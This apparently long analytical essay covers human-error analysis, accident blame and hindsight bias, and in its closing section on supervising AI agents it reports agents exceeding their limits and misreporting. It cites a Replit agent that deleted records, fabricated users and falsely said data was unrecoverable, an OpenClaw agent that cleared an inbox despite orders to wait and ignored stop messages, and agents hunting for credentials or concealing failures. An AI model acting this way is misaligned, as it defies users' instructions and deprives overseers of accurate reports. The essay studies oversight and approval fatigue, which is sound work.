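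Crews took different paths through the detailed emergency procedures, although many analysts had assumed that such procedures would lead them to behave in much the same way. These differences contributed to both successes and failures. In two other emergencies, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew had to start a last-resort method of cooling, pumping water into the reactor loop and letting it out through valves, before the steam generators boiled dry. In the complex version, two of the three level readings had failed. Some crews had the trend of the water level on display but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply that they didn't stop to analyse it.

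Every crew that missed this deadline still started the cooling before the simulated reactor core was damaged. Most teams had predicted otherwise, because they used THERP's rule that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. Under the rule for "high dependence", if the ordinary chance of failing a second task is N, the chance after a first failure is (1 + N)/2, which is at least 50 per cent. The rule makes sense when the crew remains fixed on a wrong explanation, but new evidence appears as an emergency develops, and later steps in a procedure can lead the crew back to the problem. The NRC concluded that all the methods needed a better way to handle this.

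Fourteen crews are enough to test a high estimate of the failure rate but not a low one. If seven of the fourteen fail, the true rate probably lies between 23 and 77 per cent, so an estimate of 1 per cent is clearly wrong. If none fail, the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below one in 1,000. The low probabilities that analysts assign to well-practised tasks are therefore mostly untested.

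The Halden study compared methods but didn't examine whether two teams using the same method would agree. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, describe a follow-up with crews at an American plant's simulator, in which more than one team applied each method so that researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) brings the two studies together and compares teams within each method. Teams using the same method still produced different estimates, partly because they expected the crew to find different things difficult, which is also why the two imaginary analysts of the waterworks disagree.

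An earlier test was somewhat more encouraging. In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked thirty analysts to estimate the error rates of thirty tasks for which the researchers had real data. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That accuracy is usually enough to tell a 0.1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. It is much less useful when the true rate is 10 per cent, because any estimate from 1 to 100 per cent is within a factor of ten.

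*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes another method that the NRC's staff have since developed. The method calculates the chance of running out of time separately, by comparing the spread of times that crews need with the spread of times available, as in the takeover calculations above. It then combines this with the chance that the crew fail for some other reason despite having enough time. Treating time separately may reduce disagreements about it, but analysts still have to judge what the crew will understand.

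### What a better machine gains

Even a rough human error probability is useful for judging a system that relies on human fallback. If every failed takeover causes an accident, then

accidents per hour = takeovers per hour × chance that the operator fails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine needs a takeover once in 1,000 hours and the operator fails in 10 per cent of takeovers. Engineers then improve the machine so that it needs a takeover only once in 10,000 hours, but the operator now fails in 40 per cent of them.

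| | Original machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | One in 1,000 hours | One in 10,000 hours |
| Chance that the operator fails | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Accidents | One in 10,000 hours | One in 25,000 hours |

The system is safer, but only by a factor of 2.5. Someone who assumed that operators would still fail 10 per cent of the time would have predicted one accident in 100,000 hours, a quarter of the actual rate. The improvement would disappear only if the operator failed every time. A lower starting failure rate, however, can rise by a larger factor. If the operator had originally failed in 2 per cent of takeovers, a rise to more than 20 per cent would make the improved system more dangerous than the old one.

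Loss of practice is one reason to expect some rise. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would take over from the original machine twice a year, but from the improved one only once in five years.

The failure rate can also rise when the operator has lost no skill. In 100,000 hours, the original machine needs 100 takeovers, and the operator fails in ten of them. Suppose 90 of the takeovers involve familiar problems, and the operator fails in six of these. The other ten involve unfamiliar problems, and the operator fails in four. If engineers enable the machine to handle all the familiar problems, only the ten unfamiliar ones are left. The operator still fails in four, so the failure rate rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

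The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Regular practice could restore a faded skill, but it would do little for an operator who could never handle the unfamiliar problems and may need better information or more time. The accident file would show four failures in 100,000 hours in both cases. To tell the two explanations apart, the company would need records of successful takeovers from before and after the change, sorted by the kind of problem.

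## Why the operator is blamed

An accident report usually has to name a cause, and most accidents have several. Suppose the waterworks operator starts the spare pump, doses the water even more heavily and makes the town ill. Testing a sample would have prevented this. So would cleaning the sensor, installing a second one, or setting an alarm for when the pump's rate began to climb. An investigator could truthfully name any of these omissions as a cause, but the operator's mistake tends to get the most attention.

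### The last person who could have stopped it

A human fallback acts after everything else has gone wrong, so what the operator does or fails to do is normally the last event before the harm. Some well-known statistics count this last event. The claim that human error causes 94 per cent of American road crashes comes from *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015), a short summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Investigators examined 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million, and looked for the "critical reason" for each, meaning the last event in the chain that led to it. They assigned that reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the surroundings, such as a slick road, in 2 per cent.

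NHTSA warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. Visual Expert points out that people who cite the 94 per cent figure seldom mention this warning. NHTSA itself left it out on its website, where it argued for automated vehicles by stating that 94 per cent of serious crashes are due to human error.

The warning matters because a count of last events can't show which remedy would work. An investigator using this method on the wartime B-17s would have assigned the critical reason to any pilot who retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps. Yet Alphonse Chapanis nearly eliminated those accidents by changing the shape of the levers.

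### What hindsight does to judgement

People who know how an event ended tend to think that the ending was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it.

In the first, students read a 150-word passage about an event they knew little about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence giving the outcome. Different groups read different outcomes, so most were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the information in the passage. The table shows the average estimates in one version, with 20 students in each group.

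| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with different events and groups of students, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

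Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, an investigator who knows that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was stuck open can see at once that the temperature of its discharge pipe was crucial, but the crew had to pick that reading out from hundreds of others.

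In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, which is closest to an accident inquiry, students who knew the outcome guessed how other students who didn't know it had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither instruction reduced the effect significantly, so telling investigators to put themselves in the operator's place may not help much.

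Later results are mixed but mostly support Fischhoff. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two failed attempts and one successful one, which repeated his second experiment with 890 people. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a small to moderate average effect.

Fischhoff's students judged likelihood rather than blame, but there is evidence that outcomes also affect professional blame. In 1991 Robert Caplan and two colleagues had 112 anaesthetists review cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

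### Where investigators stop asking

An investigator who finds a cause can always ask what caused it. The waterworks operator started the wrong pump because the screen showed what looked like a pump failure. It showed this because the sensor was dirty, and the sensor was dirty because the company had cut its maintenance budget. Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop at an event that seems a familiar explanation and has a known remedy. Operator error usually meets both conditions, because everyone knows people make mistakes and an organisation can always order more training.

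Ending an investigation at operator error can also suit the organisation. Meshkati quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that blaming a faulty design would mean enormous costs for shutdowns and refitting, and blaming management would threaten those in charge, but blaming operators "preserves the system". Investigators can also stop early without a bad motive, because time and money run out and the operator's actions are often the best-documented part of the accident.

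### Three Mile Island

The first official findings on Three Mile Island largely blamed the crew. Time's *Human error is to blame* describes a report in which Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff concluded that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures could have prevented the serious consequences if the operators had let them work.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it denied that their error was the fundamental cause. It held the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for the shortcomings that had misled the crew. It said the designers had neglected the operators' needs, possibly because they had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much, and had given little thought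 to a small leak that a crew would have to manage for hours.

The President's Commission and the regulator's staff mostly agreed about what the crew had done. They differed over how to prevent the next accident, and the Commission had the better evidence there, because the crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. Replacing one crew with another would probably not have been enough. The Commission also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". That seems too strong, because it also thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. The regulator's staff were judging equipment that their own agency had licensed.

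### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. In August, Soviet experts presented their account to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) based its first report on that account. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, describes operators who broke basic rules, deliberately withdrew most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. INSAG called its conclusions provisional but placed the root cause in "the so-called human element".

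Six years later, having learned much more about the reactor's design, INSAG revised this account in INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In this type of reactor, steam bubbles in the cooling water could raise the power, which then produced more steam. Operators could stop the reaction by inserting the control rods, but each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. INSAG now thought the emergency shutdown had probably helped destroy the reactor.

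It also went back over the charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| A mistake by an operator made the power collapse before the test | Apparently there was no such mistake, and the cause is unknown |
| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for about 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
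| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They left too few control rods in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but they probably didn't know how few remained |

The last charge is an example of people breaking a rule without knowing what it was for. The operators thought they needed a minimum number of rods in the core to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that having too few made the reactor unstable. The equipment that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

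The designers had known about the flaw in the rods since 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered it. The chief design engineer told other plants and promised changes, but made none.

INSAG still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot. When they could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200, with the reactor in a state that nobody had analysed. They had also withdrawn the control rods so far that even well-designed rods could not have shut the reactor down quickly.

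The first account was one-sided mainly because it came from the government that had designed, built and run the reactor, and it did not mention the flaw in the rods. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page by the Chernobyl plant itself, states that the Soviet Union knowingly exaggerated the staff's guilt. Some outsiders were sceptical even then. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's electricity generating board, as saying that a design should challenge the operator as little as possible and that here "the designer failed".

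Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty that night, spent four years in prison. *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991) attributes the accident entirely to the design. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and INSAG's findings about the test count against it. But a Soviet commission whose report INSAG reprinted gave him some support. It cited psychologists who had found the plant's staff "no better, but no worse" than those at other nuclear plants, so unusually bad operators were an unlikely explanation.

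### Air France 447 in court

BEA's technical investigation into Flight 447 ended in 2012, but the argument over responsibility continued in the French courts. Families of the victims argued that Airbus and Air France knew about the problem with the speed probes and had not prepared crews for it. The companies denied criminal liability and blamed the pilots.

In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the court found them negligent and liable in civil law, but found no proof that their negligence had definitely caused the crash. Better training would have made a good response more likely, but nobody can prove that these particular pilots would then have kept the nose down.

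The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the verdict on 21 May 2026. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The court found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure or adequately informed them. It did not rule out errors by the pilots, but said that they had done what their abilities allowed and that "nothing can be held against them".

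The thirteen other flights with iced probes support part of this judgment. Those crews don't seem to have followed the correct procedure either, so poor preparation was widespread. But none of their aircraft stalled, which suggests that something about this crew's response also mattered. "Solely and entirely" is therefore hard to defend as a description of what caused the crash. It makes more sense as a statement about legal fault, because people can contribute to an accident without being at fault if nobody has prepared them for the situation.

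The convictions are not final. Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, as Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reports. That court examines whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. As of early October 2026, there was no news of a decision.

Another French court has since reached a similar verdict. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the same maximum fine. Swiftair owned an airliner that crashed in the Sahel in 2014 while flying for Air Algérie. In that accident too, ice had affected the aircraft's sensors and the crew did not recover from a stall.

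### The Tempe prosecution

American prosecutors took the opposite course after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

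The NTSB had faulted Uber's management as well as the operator's inattention, but only her inattention led to a criminal case. One reason is that a jury can easily understand what one person did in the last few seconds, whereas a company's negligence is spread over many decisions by many people. American and French law also treat corporate crime differently, so the contrast with Flight 447 doesn't by itself show that one set of prosecutors was fairer.

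An operator in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and Flight 447.

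The idea explains why a company may want to put a person in charge of an automated system even if that person can't do much. It only partly fits Vasquez's case. Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for her inattention, but she was supposed to be watching the road and would probably have had time to act if she had been. Uber also faced some consequences, since it suspended its road tests and later sold its self-driving division.

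### Is operator error a cause or a symptom?

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however good their operators are. These systems combine interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected, with tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little slack for recovery. When failures combine in a new way, operators have to act before they can understand what is happening. Perrow thought that nuclear power had both features and that societies should abandon it.

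Perrow's theory describes the crew's confusion at Three Mile Island well, but that accident was at least partly foreseeable, because engineers had described a very similar one more than a year before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people often knew about the hazards before a disaster, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them. This makes accidents look more preventable than Perrow thought.

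Hindsight can distort that conclusion as well. Engineers write many warnings about things that never go wrong, and after an accident investigators search the files for the one that came true. A manager who ignored it may be in the same position as an operator who overlooked one alarm among a hundred. The control rods at Chernobyl are a clearer case of negligence, because the chief design engineer had acknowledged the problem and said he would fix it.

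Sidney Dekker treats operator error as a symptom of deeper trouble in a system, and so as the starting point of an investigation. In his view, people rarely come to work intending to cause an accident, so the investigator should find out why their actions made sense to them at the time. For example, the Three Mile Island crew cut the emergency cooling because they believed that the system was filling up. This approach corrects for hindsight and often points to something an organisation can change. But almost any action made sense to the person who took it, so the approach doesn't explain by itself why one crew with iced probes stalled and thirteen others didn't.

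Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Her method starts from a condition that the system must maintain, such as "the car must not drive into a person". The investigator then looks at everyone and everything responsible for maintaining it, and asks what each could do, what information each received and how each assessed the situation. In Tempe, the computer wrongly predicted Herzberg's path, the operator got no useful alert, Uber's managers rarely checked the in-car video, and Arizona did little to oversee testing.

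Leveson's method can find a problem even when no part has broken. Uber's braking delay worked as designed, and so did the stall warning on Flight 447, which stopped at very low speeds. Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that improving a model's test scores doesn't show that the whole system of people and software is safe, and that some approaches to AI safety pass responsibility to users. But Leveson's method has no obvious stopping point. An inquiry that finds fault with the computer, the operator, the company and the state may leave nobody feeling obliged to act.

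### The case for individual responsibility

James Reason did much to popularise the view that accidents have organisational causes, but he still thought operators should sometimes be blamed. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he argued for a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but know that reckless behaviour will have consequences. Punishing honest mistakes leads workers to hide them, and careful workers lose confidence in the system if reckless colleagues go unpunished.

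To decide where a case belongs, Reason recommended asking whether the person intended harm, was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a workable rule. He also recommended Neil Johnston's "substitution test", in which the investigator asks whether another person with the same training and experience might have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the individual is probably pointless.

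The Three Mile Island crew pass this test fairly clearly, because the Davis-Besse operators did much the same thing. The crew of Flight 447 pass it for not using the procedure, but less clearly for holding the nose up, which is the best support for the manufacturers' case in court. However, crews differ, and a design may still need changing if thirteen crews cope with it and the fourteenth has a fatal crash.

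Vasquez is harder to judge. Watching a television show while responsible for a test car looks like a knowing breach of a rule. Yet Uber's occasional checks had caught other operators breaking its phone rule. That doesn't make her behaviour acceptable, but it suggests that the company needed to do more than find better operators.

### What changes after the blame

Removing a bad operator can make a system safer, but usually by less than people expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 operators who take over equally often and fail in 10 per cent of takeovers overall. Five of them fail half the time, so the other 95 fail in about 7.9 per cent of their takeovers. Replacing all five with people as good as the rest would reduce the overall failure rate from 10 to 7.9 per cent, while a design change that halved everyone's failure rate would reduce it to 5 per cent. The company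 also can't easily identify the five from accidents alone, because three quarters of the failures involve one of the other 95.

Designs sometimes change even when the operator is blamed, because a large disaster creates pressure to fix the machine. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers replaced the control rods in other reactors of the same type, cut the time needed to insert them from 18 to 12 seconds and added a faster shutdown system. They began making such improvements immediately, while the official account still blamed the staff. The Soviet commission later noted that this account fitted poorly with the list of repairs. AP reports that the loss of Flight 447 also led to new rules on airspeed sensors and changes in pilot training. Much of this happened long before any court convicted the companies.

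The verdict may matter more after small incidents, when there is no such pressure and "the operator made a mistake" is enough to end the investigation. Blaming operators also affects whether they report incidents. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but made the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of this increase must be due to the new duty to report, so it doesn't show how much the protection alone contributed.

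## People supervising AI agents

Many software developers now do a job much like the waterworks operator's. They work with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. A developer might ask an agent to fix a fault in an online shop. The agent reads the code, edits several files, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. As the fallback, the developer has to stop the agent if it goes wrong and repair whatever it breaks.

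Some agents pause before a step that could do damage, such as deleting a folder, and show a permission prompt that the user approves or refuses. Others work for minutes or hours and leave the user to check the result.

### How the job differs from a control room

Supervising an agent can involve far more decisions than watching a well-automated plant. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Claude Code's maker, Anthropic, says that permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If a developer gets 200 prompts in a day and needs 30 seconds to understand each one (both figures are invented), understanding them takes 100 minutes. Unlike an alarm flood, which means that something is wrong, permission prompts arrive all day while everything is fine, so answering them is more like watching Mackworth's clock for a double jump.

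An overseer would also need to follow more than the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools, changes of plan and exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than people can properly review them.

Much of the information a supervisor has about an agent's work comes from the agent itself. A pressure gauge works independently of the controller, but an agent's summary comes from the same system that did the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents' reports concealed failures, and others in which a model's written reasoning left out what had influenced its answer. But a developer who has time can usually open the changed files, read a log of the commands and run the program, which provides a more complete record than the crew at Three Mile Island had.

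Agents also fail in ways that are hard to list beforehand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent had trouble logging in and began searching the computer for other credentials. Both actions look like ordinary problem-solving taken too far. Nuclear plants dealt with unforeseen failures by having crews check a few vital functions. A list of vital functions is harder to write for an agent that might edit a website in the morning and a payroll in the afternoon.

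Nuclear operators and airline pilots need licences and practise emergencies in simulators. A person can start supervising an agent without any training, and is usually also the customer who wants the work finished. Licensed operators can still fail, as half of the crews at Halden did in the harder version of the leak test, but those crews had at least rehearsed a leak.

One person may also run several agents at once. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If checking the result takes 15 seconds, the robotics formula for remote operators gives 45/15 + 1 = 4 agents per person. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Longer stretches don't necessarily let one person cover more agents, because they leave more work to check.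 If checking always takes a third as long as the stretch itself, one person can still cover only four agents.

Someone supervising an agent can often stop it without causing harm, which is a large advantage over a pilot, who can't pause an aircraft to think. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action were equally likely to be irreversible, a run of 100 would still have a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one irreversible action. Such actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most runs would have a lower chance and a few a much higher one. The 0.8 per cent estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model saw each one in isolation.

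### What developers actually do

Little research has yet examined how people oversee agents in their ordinary work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits on what it could touch, worked out a plan with it, and divided the task into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because small pieces finish quickly and are easy to check afterwards. Some developers noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway worked poorly. One developer said that new instructions didn't get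 the agent back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

That left the review at the end, where developers took several shortcuts. Many judged the work by the plan they had agreed with the agent, assuming that the agent had followed it. This is like relying on the light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Many also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are better evidence than a plan because they involve running the program, but when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task may appear in both.

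Developers also skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. If each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of requests, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but if they make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both will be wrong on 10 per cent and asking the second agent won't help catch errors.

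Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, because reading someone else's code is slow, and a developer who asks for a correction may have to reread all of it in case the agent changed something else. But the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Developers described their own habits, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for hours.

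Other surveys suggest that developers want fewer but better chances to intervene. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 users, was subtle bugs that pass review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, before giving agents more autonomy, they wanted the agents to be reliable, limited in what they could do and easy to observe, and their actions to be reversible.

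### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another may stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. The evidence most often cited for it is that users seldom refuse. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 per cent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that people are reviewing carelessly. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate), a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of prompts. A more informative finding is that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a decision about the whole task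 than with repeated requests to run commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI classifier that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The full breakdown can be calculated from the totals in the post.

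| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

These numbers come from Anthropic, which was explaining why it was replacing permission prompts with its own product. The testers had nothing to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own work might read more carefully. The decline over a session looks like the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and they would have caught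 fewer commands anyway. Still, ordinary users would have to differ greatly from the testers for the 13.6 per cent figure to be consistent with good supervision.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check, raising the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers' failures had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise.

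Asking people to be more suspicious might not help much either. Suppose that the testers refused harmless prompts as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, about 3 per cent of the time. Their sensitivity, in the terms of signal detection theory, would then be

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

With that sensitivity, a person who wanted to catch half of the dangerous commands would also have to refuse about 22 per cent of the harmless ones. The figure is rough because it combines two different groups of people. A person who read each command would also become better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but reading them becomes tedious when there are many prompts.

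Some users choose not to approve each action. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where the user approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those using the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

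### Do experienced users supervise better?

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

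Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both interpretations. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, and the 5 per cent interruption rate doesn't count those refusals, so the rise in interruptions partly replaces them. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions are those who found the tool good enough to keep using.

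A rise in interruptions doesn't show that users caught more dangerous actions, because users also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic used its model to classify 500,000 interruptions. By its count, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough help to continue alone. Finding out whether users caught more dangerous actions would require a test like the one with planted commands.

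People seem to supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's customers, 87 per cent of agent actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. However, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a Level 3 car's request for the driver to take over, these questions help when the system detects that it is in difficulty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

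Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That is good for productivity, but it also gives people less practice at spotting and correcting errors.

### Three late interventions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with an AI agent from the company Replit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts the case from a report in Fortune. Lemkin had written his most important restrictions in capital letters, and the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records about executives. It also produced 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent falsely told him it could not.

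Lemkin was present and had given clear orders, but the orders were only text for the agent to interpret, so nothing stopped the deletion when the agent didn't follow them. To find out how bad the damage was, he first asked the agent that had caused it. Its answer was wrong, and anyone who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

Huang argues that a user might approve 47 operations, each reasonable by itself, without ever approving the result they produce together. This helps explain why more prompts may not make an agent safer. But if the user approves the result in advance, the agent may then do something else, a risk also faced by the developers who relied on plans.

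In the second case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent began clearing the inbox anyway. She sent two differently worded orders to stop, which had no effect, and then went to the computer and shut down the program by hand. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her post of 23 February: "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

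Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and knew what to do, so the takeover failed at the fourth step, acting. The agent received her stop messages as ordinary conversation, and the control that worked was in another room. Some commenters on her post said OpenClaw was programmed to halt if it received a message containing only the word "stop". If so, she was in much the same position as the B-17 pilots who reached for the wrong lever, and a clearly marked stop button would have been better than expecting her to remember the right word.

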